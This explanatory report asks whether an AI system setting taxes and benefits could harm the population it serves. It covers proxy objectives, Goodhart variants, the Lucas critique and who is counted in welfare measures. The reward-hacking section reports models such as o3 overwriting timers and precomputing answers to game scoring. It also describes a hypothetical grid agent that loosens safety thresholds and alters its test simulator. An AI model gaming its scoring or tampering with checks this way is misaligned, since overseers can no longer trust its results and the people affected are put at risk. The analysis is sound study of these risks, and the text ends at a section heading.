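# Could an AI Economic Manager Harm the Population It Serves?

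## What is an AI economic manager, and how close are governments to having one?

An AI economic manager is an AI system with the authority to set taxes and welfare payments in pursuit of a stated objective, such as higher income per head or a lower poverty rate. No country appears to have one. However, researchers have built software that searches for good tax policies inside simulated economies, and governments already use software to assess tax returns, check benefit claims and sort households by need. An AI economic manager would combine the two across a whole population, so an error in its tax schedule would affect nearly everyone.

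In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), the Oxford researchers Mökander and Schroeder imagine such a system in a state whose politicians agree to reduce economic inequality and leave the choice of taxes to a machine. They think such agreement is highly unlikely and do not recommend the arrangement, but want to see what it would involve. Policymakers would first have to decide the goal, which variables the machine may change, and which data it may use. They would also have to decide whether the machine may put its own policies into force, as it does in the example.

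### Objective, instruments, information, authority

The objective is a number that the system tries to raise or lower. For inequality a common choice is the Gini index, which compares every person's income with every other person's. If $n$ people have incomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the average income is $\bar{x}$, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 as one person comes to have all of it. For four people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the index is 0.25. If all four incomes are halved, it is still 0.25. If the three higher incomes are instead cut to 10, it falls to 0, a perfect score, although nobody has gained any money.

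This makes the Gini index a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want but captures only part of it. Mökander and Schroeder recognise this and suggest a constraint against levelling down, such as the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a society should do as well as it can by its worst-off members. Even that constraint needs careful wording. In the four-person example, the poorest person has 10 before and after the levelling, so a rule that counts only that person's income scores the two situations the same.

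A social welfare function is a more general kind of objective, a formula that combines the wellbeing of many people into one score. Different formulas can rank the same policies differently, and economic data cannot determine which formula to use. If one policy leaves two people with incomes of 10 and 90, and another leaves both with 45, adding up the incomes ranks the unequal outcome higher, 100 to 90. Adding up their square roots, which makes extra money count for less the richer a person is, ranks the equal outcome higher, 13.4 to 12.6.

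The instruments are the things the system can change. They include what the state taxes, the tax rates, the deductions and the credits. An AI economic manager would also control transfers, which are payments such as child benefit or unemployment benefit for which the recipient provides nothing in exchange. Taxes and transfers together determine the effective marginal tax rate, the share of the next pound earned that goes to the state through tax or lost benefits. A benefit claimant who earns an extra £100, pays £20 of it in tax and loses £50 of benefit keeps £30. The effective marginal rate is 70 per cent, and possibly neither the tax office nor the benefits office chose it. A system in charge of both taxes and benefits could set that rate deliberately or get rid of it. Mökander and Schroeder nonetheless see good reasons to keep the number of instruments small. A system of the kind they describe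 gives no weight to anything outside its goal and explicit constraints, so each extra instrument is another way to improve its score at the expense of something they leave out.

The system would need data on income, wealth, attitudes and behaviour detailed enough to show how particular groups respond to particular policies. Mökander and Schroeder think that every financial transaction would have to be digital and linked to a central national data infrastructure. Even Sweden, which has a highly digitised economy and high trust in institutions, does not meet that condition, and most countries fall well short of it.

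Authority is the extent to which the system's choices take effect without a person's agreement. A program that computes an ideal tax schedule and sends it to the finance ministry has no authority, even though it has an objective, some notional instruments and plenty of information.

### Automating a rule and optimising a policy

When a government automates policy, legislators set a rule and a computer applies it. For example, the law might set a 20 per cent tax on income above £12,000, and software would calculate what each taxpayer owes. Optimising policy means that people set a goal, such as lowering the Gini index, and the computer finds the rule. It might choose a tax rate of 20 per cent, or 27, and may change it the next year. Mökander and Schroeder draw this distinction but warn against drawing it too sharply, since a system that optimises policy will usually also automate much routine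 work.

Sparks and Jayaram, whose 2022 article Mökander and Schroeder discuss, argue that "rule by automation" frees people from the arbitrary will of officials and so deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. This argument probably does not extend to optimisation. Taxpayers who know a fixed rule can plan around it and tell when someone has misapplied it, and both become harder if the rule changes whenever the data change.

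The technique that Mökander and Schroeder have in mind is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Applied to taxes, the loop would run like this. The system reads the state of the economy, sets taxes, waits for people to respond, and measures the objective again. That measurement is its reward. It then adjusts its way of choosing taxes, so that choices which earned high rewards become more likely, and goes round again. What it is looking for is the way of choosing that maximises

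$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

the expected total of the rewards $r_t$ over all periods $t$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later periods count. With a low $\gamma$ the system will favour quick gains, whatever comes after them.

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error. It divides its effort between exploitation, which means repeating what has worked, and exploration, which means trying something else in case it works better. Exploration in a board game leads to a few lost games, but in a tax system it means charging some people a rate that nobody yet has reason to think is right, to see how they respond. Mökander and Schroeder point out that the results of ordinary policy experiments often don't hold where the policy is later applied, and that this system would have a scientific advantage because it would experiment on the same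 population it governs. They also acknowledge that this treats the population as experimental subjects. The AI Economist, a research project that applies reinforcement learning to tax policy, avoids the problem by keeping the learning inside a simulation.

### A scale of authority

How much harm any such system could do depends heavily on how much of its output takes effect unreviewed. Five levels are worth separating.

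Level 1, forecasting: the system predicts revenue, or the effects of a policy, and people draw up the options and choose among them.

Level 2, advising: the system proposes particular rates or rules, which ministers and legislators may adopt or ignore.

At level 3, the system decides individual people's cases by applying existing rates and rules, for example to grant a benefit or assess a tax bill.

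At level 4, the system may set rates within limits fixed in advance. For example, it could move the top rate of income tax between 40 and 45 per cent once a year.

Level 5, setting rates and benefits freely: the system chooses the whole schedule and changes it when its objective calls for a change.

An AI economic manager in the full sense starts at level 4. Level 4 differs in kind from level 3 because levels 4 and 5 involve optimisation, while level 3 need only involve automation. At level 3, a government could have software handle every tax assessment and benefit claim while parliament still set every rate. The boundary above level 2 is weaker in practice than on paper, because a minister who signs whatever schedule the software proposes has delegated the decision, regardless of who holds the legal authority to make it.

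### Where governments stood in late 2026

Forecasting and simulation are established uses of AI in policy design, and Mökander and Schroeder treat them as such. The more consequential systems sit at level 3 or just below it. Peru's welfare-targeting system, SISFOH, uses administrative data to classify households by poverty, and its algorithms support decisions about who is eligible for social support. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, whose case study of SISFOH appears in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* (2026), argue that such a system affects how the government defines poverty and whom it regards as deserving help, as well as the speed of administration. So a classification system with no power over benefit rates can still change who receives money. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which both harmed very large numbers of people, also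 involved applying rules to cases rather than setting rates.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious national plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one. The government's account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". It adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general on their ability and speed in adopting the technology.

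The first steps were more modest. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The same month the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The tax agent comes closest to an AI economic manager. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes it as a tool for data verification and tax review, so it helps to check tax that existing law imposes.

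The project also shows signs of extending to policy. Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026) reported that the minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, spoke in June of using agentic AI in designing public services, policies and procedures. In August, a workshop for more than 100 federal officials launched the project's strand on strategy, foresight and policy. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gave the strand's stated principle as "Human leads, AI enables", which would put the policy work at level 2.

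On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared technical platform called FedAI. Two days later, *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that FedAI had enlisted 17 partners. The Cabinet also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant through which the public will reach government services from March 2027. Mira will first handle work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The 50 per cent target remains, but *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, now describes it as a transition to models "supported by Agentic AI". The new wording may partly reflect translation, but the difference affects what would count as success. After the April announcement, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information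 officer of the company Reem Finance, said that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted or AI-enabled services. He told Computer Weekly, in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that problems of trust, governance and accountability still constrained fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, respectively a former assistant director-general of UNESCO and a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the plan "reckless" in an April 2026 commentary. Their main objection is that an AI agent's mistake can reach thousands of people before anyone notices, while a caseworker's mistake hurts one. They also object to judging ministries by speed of adoption, which they call a vendor's metric. Speed of adoption is itself a proxy objective, in this case one that people optimise. A minister judged on it has a reason to convert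 a service before it is ready.

Even on its boldest reading, the UAE plan reaches level 3. The April statement mentions neither tax rates nor benefit levels.

Albania's case has attracted more attention but involves much less authority. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a digital assistant on the government's online portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", and that the list of 16 cabinet members left Diella out. Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the appointment violated the constitution, he did not describe the role as a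 ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). In remarks quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), Rama denied delegating either the responsibility to govern or final decisions, and described Diella's job as processing data and giving fast answers.

A year later, Diella did not appear to have done much procurement either. In October 2025 an Albanian IT specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot". In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still described AI in public procurement as about to start. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) gave the start as that autumn, while an undated government notice, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gave it as the autumn of the following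 year. Meanwhile, El País reported that prosecutors had placed the head and deputy head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest in an investigation whose allegations include rigged tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, a claim that the software is incorruptible does not cover the people who build, run and answer for it. Diella has no role in taxes or benefits.

No government is known to let an AI system set tax rates or benefit levels, even within limits. This isn't based on a survey of all the world's finance ministries, so a small or unannounced scheme could exist. The closest familiar equivalent is the formula many countries use to raise pensions each year in line with prices or wages. It changes a benefit rate without a new vote, but legislators wrote it, anyone can work out its result in advance, and it does not search for better policies.

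### Where the harm could come from

If a government moved to level 4 or 5, the concern would be population-level harm, which reaches a large share of a population through one policy or system, rather than separate errors in individual cases. Such harm could arise in three ways, which need separate treatment because a fix for one may not fix another.

The objective may be wrong. A system told only to minimise the Gini index can succeed by making everyone equally poor, as in the example of the four incomes of 10.

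An AI economic manager with a sound objective could still harm people if its model of the economy is wrong. For example, a system instructed to raise the incomes of the poorest tenth might predict that a higher top tax rate will pay for larger transfers. If high earners then work less or move their money abroad, the expected revenue does not arrive, and the poorest tenth lose payments they had come to count on.

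Or the system may work exactly as instructed. Mökander and Schroeder focus on this possibility, arguing that much of the trouble with AI in government comes from systems that work "too well". In their thought experiment, the goal has democratic backing and the system pursues it competently. Yet it shuts out political values that compete with equality, such as individual freedom, and uses taxpayers as means to a target. It also learns what shapes their attitudes and uses this to change them. In principle, citizens choose the ends and science supplies the means, but a system that changes what citizens want also influences the ends. Mökander and Schroeder do see one democratic benefit in the approach, because someone has to write the goal down explicitly and the public can then argue about it.

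Better data and more testing are the obvious way to fix a faulty model of the economy, but if a system's objective is too narrow, they would make it more effective at pursuing that objective.

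## How can pursuing a stated economic objective leave people worse off?

Suppose a government tells an AI economic manager to raise average consumption. People also value their health and free time, which this objective doesn't count. Both can use resources that could raise consumption instead. The money that pays a nurse could buy consumer goods, and an hour of rest could be an hour of paid work. An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for the actions with the highest score, will make these exchanges if it searches hard enough, because each one raises the score, which doesn't include the loss of health or free time.

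Pursuing a stated economic objective can lead to proxy failure, in which the proxy objective rises while the thing it stands for falls. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Sven Neth, gives GDP as an example of a proxy for welfare. Proxy failure can happen even if the manager is neither hostile to health nor mistaken about the economy.

Each step of this argument can fail. A vaccination programme may raise both health and income, so a manager scored on income has reason to pay for it. A weak optimiser may never find the harmful trade-offs. (An average can also hide who gains and who loses, but that is a separate problem.) The argument therefore needs to specify more exactly when the harm happens and how large it is.

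### An economy with two goods

Suppose that only consumption, $c$, and health, $h$, matter to people, and that the two together can use at most 100 units of resources. Welfare is

$$W = \ln c + \ln h.$$

The logarithm makes each extra unit of a good worth less the more of that good people already have. The manager's score counts only consumption, $c$. The economy starts with 20 units of consumption and 50 of health, which leaves 30 units idle.

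| Consumption (the score) | Health | Welfare with logarithms | Welfare with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 6.91 | 11.54 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 | 12.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 10.95 |

The manager first puts the idle resources to use. Consumption rises to 50, health stays the same, and welfare rises from 6.91 to 7.82, the highest level this economy can reach. After that, the manager can raise its score only by taking resources from health. Each transfer lowers welfare, but welfare stays above its starting level until consumption passes about 88.7. When consumption is 90 and health is 10, people are slightly worse off than before the manager arrived. At 99 and 1, they are much worse off. Welfare has no lower limit, because $\ln h$ falls without limit as health approaches zero.

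A government that reviewed the manager's work at 50 and 50 would find nothing wrong. Consumption would have more than doubled, and even a careful check of the health service would find no decline. A manager told to maximise welfare itself would have made exactly the same changes up to that point, so the government could not tell from the record which manager it had. The early success is real, but it is no evidence of what happens once the two objectives lead to different policies.

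The size of the loss depends on the welfare formula. With square roots in place of logarithms, welfare is 14.1 at the even split and 10 when everything goes to consumption. The manager still does harm, but the harm is limited, and people do not fall below their starting position until consumption passes about 97. Both formulas give diminishing returns and have the same best point, but the logarithmic formula penalizes having almost no health more heavily.

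A legal minimum for health would also change the result. If the minimum were 20, the manager would stop at 80 and 20. Under the logarithmic formula, people would end up with 7.38, which is less than they could have had but more than they started with.

### When is the loss guaranteed?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make the general version of this argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe each state $s$ of the world by $L$ attributes, such as consumption and health. They assume that people want more of each attribute, so the utility function $U$, which gives the value of a state, rises whenever any attribute rises. A cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute, and because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$. Both functions are continuous, meaning that they have no sudden jumps. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.

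The designer gives the machine a proxy objective based on only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible states, and the proxy either reaches its highest possible value or grows without limit.

The first result is that if this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If health were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the resources on consumption and get a higher score, so that state would not be final. This alone does not show that people end up worse off, because the floor may be comfortable or the gains elsewhere may be worth more.

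The main theorem concerns people's overall utility. Take any level of utility $u$ and collect all the states that are affordable and at least that good, ignoring the floors for the moment:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}.$$

The condition is that this set is compact for every $u$, meaning that it contains its boundary and does not extend infinitely in any direction. In economic terms, raising or lowering any attribute far enough must produce a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$.

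When the condition holds, completely optimising a proxy that omits at least one attribute brings utility down to any chosen level $u$ or below, however low, provided an omitted attribute $k$ can fall far enough. For each choice of $u$, proxy and $k$, there is a threshold $B$, and this happens whenever the floor under $k$ is lower than $B$. The proxy must be continuous and rise with each attribute it counts. If it climbs unevenly and never settles, utility may recover at times but keeps dropping to $u$ or below. When the condition does not hold, this outcome is not guaranteed, and a machine could completely optimise at least one such proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

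Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a set of assumptions that is enough to make the sets compact. The benefit of another unit of an attribute, relative to the resources needed to provide it, must never rise as people get more of the attribute, and must shrink towards zero. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. The resources needed for another unit must also stay above some fixed positive amount. Diminishing returns are a common assumption in economics, so the theorem is not limited to unusual cases. But the separate terms leave out interactions between real attributes, such as ill people enjoying their consumption less.

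Choosing the counted attributes more carefully does not remove the problem. In one example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a content recommendation website whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. When they optimised each possible pair of these attributes, utility eventually fell below its starting level. They show that regularly revising the objective can prevent this under further assumptions, including that people can tell which attributes matter most at each stage.

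The theorem describes what would happen if a floor were low enough, but the floors in a real economy may not be. Neth illustrates this with an economy that has two goods, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can go below zero. True utility is $x + y$, the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy counts only $x$. The optimiser always finishes at about 4.25 units of $x$ and none of $y$. If the economy started with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off with the bad proxy than with no optimiser.

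Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. That seems too strict, since proxy failure can still happen with such functions, as in the square-root version of the consumption example. He instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When this condition holds, the first result implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. Actual Balance requires only that people can say which states are better than today's, so welfare does not have to be a number.

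This is probably the most useful form of the argument for policy because someone could check it. With square roots, Actual Balance holds in the example, since the economy started at a welfare of 11.54 and could reach at most 10 with no health. With logarithms and a legal minimum of 20 units of health, Actual Balance fails, and the manager does some good. A government could check a real objective by asking, for each thing it leaves out, whether people would accept the bare minimum of that thing in return for as much as possible of everything else. Hardly anyone would accept that trade for health, but people might accept it for the number of post offices.

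These results describe where complete optimisation ends, but not how quickly a manager would get there. A slow or clumsy manager might take decades, or never arrive. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a sufficiently restrained optimiser can improve on the starting position even when its proxy contains very little information about what people want. So a poor objective can be worth having when optimisation is limited. The danger comes from making the optimiser stronger without changing the objective.

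### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed a version of this problem well before anyone applied it to AI. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Plan targets in the Soviet economy are a familiar case. The slogan covers several different failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. Its examples involve such things as wind speeds and exam marks, so the tax and welfare examples here are illustrations added by this report.

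Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. If a manager tries 500 benefit schedules in small pilots and adopts the one with the largest measured income gain, the winner is probably a good schedule, but it probably also had a lucky pilot. If true effects and errors both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a schedule with a measured gain £1,000 per household above average will deliver a gain about £500 above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It mostly leads to smaller gains than expected, and the households in this example are still better off.

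In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the economy into conditions where the old relationship no longer applies. Suppose small cuts to unemployment benefit have moved some claimants into jobs that left them better off, so the manager treats employment as a measure of how well claimants are doing. It then cuts the benefit to almost nothing. Employment keeps rising because people take any job at any wage, while those who cannot work have almost no income. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the theoretical problems facing AI systems that are part of the world they act on, considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. It describes the remedy for regressional error as fairly simple, since a statistician can estimate the error and discount for it. That remedy does not work for extremal Goodhart, because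 nobody can estimate the error in conditions that have never occurred.

Causal Goodhart arises when the manager's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, the number of people claiming a benefit may be a fair guide to hardship. If the manager makes the form longer and requires more interviews, fewer people claim, but hardship stays the same or gets worse. This can happen even when the manager understands the system perfectly, so more data would not help.

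Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A government that wants more new businesses might offer a tax credit to firms with fewer than ten employees. A firm with 45 employees could then split into five companies of nine, raising the number of small businesses without anyone having started one. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

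The harm depends partly on the kind of errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error, and examine what happens to the goal when the measure is very high. With bell-curve errors, they find only a weak effect. If huge errors are more common than equally huge values of the goal, most of the highest-scoring cases have huge errors, and among those cases higher scores go with lower values of the goal.

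That analysis treats the error as unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop this assumption. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, they find that for high thresholds $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + k}{a + b + 2k}\, m,$$

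where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $k$ the covariance between them. If the goal varies twice as much as the error and the two are unrelated, two thirds of the measured improvement is genuine, however hard the manager optimises. They call this benign. In another of their examples, very large errors are common and tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected value of the goal then shrinks towards zero as the score rises. For one setting of the error distribution, doubling the score cuts the goal to a quarter.

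The same activity can lead to these two very different outcomes, and a government could not tell which to expect without studying the errors in its statistics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that the severe version may apply to almost any algorithm that works in a complex environment and changes it. An algorithm that manages an economy fits that description, but their suggestion rests on mathematics, not economic data.

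### The Lucas critique

A manager with a perfect objective could still go wrong because people change their behaviour when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas criticised economic models in 1976 for failing to account for this. Economists estimate these models from past behaviour, which depended partly on the policies people lived under and expected to continue. Under a new policy people will act differently, so the estimates may no longer hold.

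Suppose households have occasionally received a surprise tax rebate of £500 and saved most of it. A manager that studies this history concludes that rebates hardly affect spending. It then starts paying a rebate every time incomes dip. Households come to count on the money and stop saving for bad months. When the manager withdraws the rebate, expecting little effect on spending, families no longer have savings to fall back on.

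Goodhart's law concerns a measure that stops tracking the goal, but the Lucas critique applies even when the government has chosen exactly the right goal, because a change of policy can alter people's behaviour and make predictions inaccurate. A system that keeps learning would have some protection, because it would adjust to the new behaviour. But each adjustment is another change of policy, and the population would meanwhile be learning how the system responds. Past data would be least reliable for the large, unfamiliar reforms that such a system might be most valued for finding.

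### Do real AI systems exploit their scoring?

Unlike mathematical optimisers, real AI systems may not always find the highest score. Most of the evidence of AI systems gaming a score, which researchers call reward hacking, comes from programming tests. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test built from long engineering tasks, defines reward hacking as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work. Examples include editing the marking program and recovering hidden answers.

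METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's model o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a program scores automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 per cent. On one task it did so in all 21 runs, typically by working out the answer beforehand and storing it, so that its program seemed very fast. On another it sometimes overwrote the timer that measured its speed.

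o3 showed this behaviour more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of METR's tasks. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although the tasks were also harder and the supporting software was different. If the visible scoring was the reason, an AI economic manager could have the same problem, because its objective would be written into law or policy and the system would have the exact scoring rules.

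METR saw similar behaviour in other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) later stated that an automated review of reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 had detected many cases of cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that involve using software tools and offer opportunities for shortcuts. Models took the shortcuts at very different rates, from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models, including R1-Zero, tried to change a task's constraints to succeed at it.

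R1-Zero is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, the method that an AI economic manager would probably use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, compares R1-Zero's exploit rate of 13.9 per cent with DeepSeek-V3's 0.6 per cent. Training a model to earn a higher score may therefore also train it to exploit the scoring. The survey treats the comparison as suggestive because it covers only one model family.

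An AI system that behaves well in one test may not behave well in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of loophole in 21 text-based games and recorded which models used them. A model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, and results varied widely even between loopholes of the same type. This suggests that a government would learn little about how a system would handle housing benefit by testing it thoroughly on income tax.

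None of these systems was running an economy, and a faked speed record does little damage. Marklund and colleagues point out that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually correct the objective once they spot the problem. They worry about the problems nobody has spotted, because there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent's score improves, but the risk of a large blackout grows.

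### Would a system that understands people avoid this?

The manager in the consumption example has only a formula to work from, whereas a modern language model can draw on much broader knowledge. If a government asked it to make people more prosperous, it would infer without being told that they do not want wealth at the expense of their health, and it might refuse to run down the health service even if its written objective never mentioned health.

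High rates of exploitation are not inevitable in capable models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts and still completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks, so its restraint was not due to a lack of ability. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4.6 had low rates of exploitation and high rates of honest wins.

But a model can understand what a user wants and still not do it. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project by a participant in an AI safety course, repeated one of METR's tasks with o3. Another language model judged that o3 exploited the scoring in all 10 runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, which suggests that o3 had not simply misunderstood what the user wanted. Adding an instruction that told the model more about its situation reduced the figure to 3 in 10. Ten runs are very few, and o3 is no longer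 a recent model. Even so, the result suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on how a prompt is worded, and that clearer instructions alone may not stop it from exploiting the scoring.

The tests also mostly measure failures other than the one in the consumption example. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes several forms of reward hacking, including exploiting tests, tampering with the system that runs them, and putting too little effort into qualities that nobody measures. Moving an economy from 50 and 50 to 90 and 10 is an example of the last form. The manager raises consumption as instructed, without tampering with anything. The audit in *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt to cheat only when the agent's commands show that it meant to exploit the scoring, so a finance ministry using a similar rule would not flag the manager. A score of zero for cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model would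 protect what its objective leaves out.

A language model might still protect things its stated objective leaves out, such as health. It would then have to depart from that objective and act on its own view of what people want, including how much consumption a given amount of health is worth and whose health to protect.

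## Whose welfare would the system count, and who decides?

Average income, the poverty rate and the Gini index all depend on who is counted. They can improve because life has got better for the people counted, or because some of those people are no longer counted. An AI economic manager could affect both how people live and who is counted, since taxes and benefits influence who stays healthy, who moves abroad and who keeps in touch with the benefits office.

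Suppose five people have incomes of 2, 8, 10, 10 and 20, and the poverty line is 5. The mean income is 10, the Gini index is 0.30 and the poverty rate is 20 per cent. Removing only the person with an income of 2 from the count raises the mean to 12, lowers the Gini index to 0.19 and reduces the poverty rate to zero. Of the four figures, only total income gets worse, falling from 50 to 48.

The manager could instead end poverty by taking 3 from the richest person and giving it to the poorest, which leaves incomes of 5, 8, 10, 10 and 17. The mean stays at 10 and the Gini index falls only to 0.21. Losing the poorest person therefore scores better than helping them on mean income and the Gini index, and equally well on poverty. The incentive continues after that loss, because the mean is then 12 and three of the four remaining people are below it. Losing those three as well would leave one person,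 with a mean income of 20, a Gini index of 0 and no poverty.

People can leave the count in at least three ways. The poorest person might die, perhaps because a benefit cut left them without heating or medicine. They might emigrate because support has become too hard to get, and the national figures would be the same whether they were better or worse off abroad. Or the government might calculate poverty from its own register of households and remove the person after a missed interview. Automated systems have already removed eligible people from benefit rolls. A person removed from the register still lives in the country, with an income of 2 or possibly less, because their payments stop too. A household survey could find someone missing from the register, and death records would show a rise in deaths, but neither would show how an emigrant is doing.

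A reinforcement learning system repeats whatever has raised its reward. A stricter identity check that shortens the register could raise the reward, so the manager could end up removing people without planning to.

A real economy offers some natural protection against this. The example assumes that the other four incomes stay the same, but the person earning 20 may depend on the others as workers or customers. A manager scored on average income would therefore usually lower its score by driving productive people away. But this protects people according to what they contribute to other people's incomes. People who are too ill or too old to work and who rely on benefits may contribute little that the score includes, and their absence would even free money for everyone else.

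### Keeping the dead in the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, call it a glaring paradox that the death of a poor person lowers every commonly used measure of poverty. They compare it with a flaw that the economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1976. The poverty rate does not change when poor people become poorer, because it only counts how many there are. Economists responded with measures of how far people fall below the line. One widely used family of these is

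$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{poor}} \left(\frac{z - Y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $z$ is the poverty line, $Y_i$ is a poor person's income and $n$ is the size of the population. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary poverty rate, and higher values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the deepest poverty. With $\alpha = 1$, the five incomes give a score of 0.12. The measure does respond if the poorest person's income falls from 2 to 1, but if that person dies the score is still zero.

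Kanbur and Mukherjee's remedy is to keep people in the count after they die. They choose a normal lifespan $L$ of around 80 years and include everyone born within the last $L$ years, alive or dead. Ideally, each person who died early is counted with the income they would have had today. That income is hard to estimate, so Kanbur and Mukherjee also work out a simple case in which incomes never change and one new person replaces each person who dies. If people with income $Y_i$ live for $l_i$ years, the count includes $L/l_i$ of them, rounded up to a whole number. Suppose five people are alive and only one is poor, with an income of 2. People on that income die at 45, and everyone else lives to 80. The count then includes two poor people, one living and one dead, out of six. The poverty rate is 33 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among the living.

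The correction can make a large difference in real data. Baland, Decerf and Cassan, in *Too young to die*, combine poverty and early death in a single measure of deprivation. They find that leaving out early deaths understates total world deprivation in 2014 by at least 30 per cent, substantially changes how countries rank, and can reverse the apparent trend within a country.

Kanbur and Mukherjee's measure would be only a partial fix, though, as an objective for an AI economic manager. If the poorest of the five people dies and nobody takes their place, the poverty rate stays at 20 per cent, so the death neither improves nor worsens the manager's score. To give the manager a reason to prevent deaths, the government would have to score an early death as worse than a life in poverty. The correction also leaves out emigrants and people missing from the register. A government could extend it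 by freezing the list on the day the manager takes charge and following everyone on it, but it would then need to know the incomes of people living abroad and decide how to count children and immigrants who arrive later.

### Which objectives reward a smaller population?

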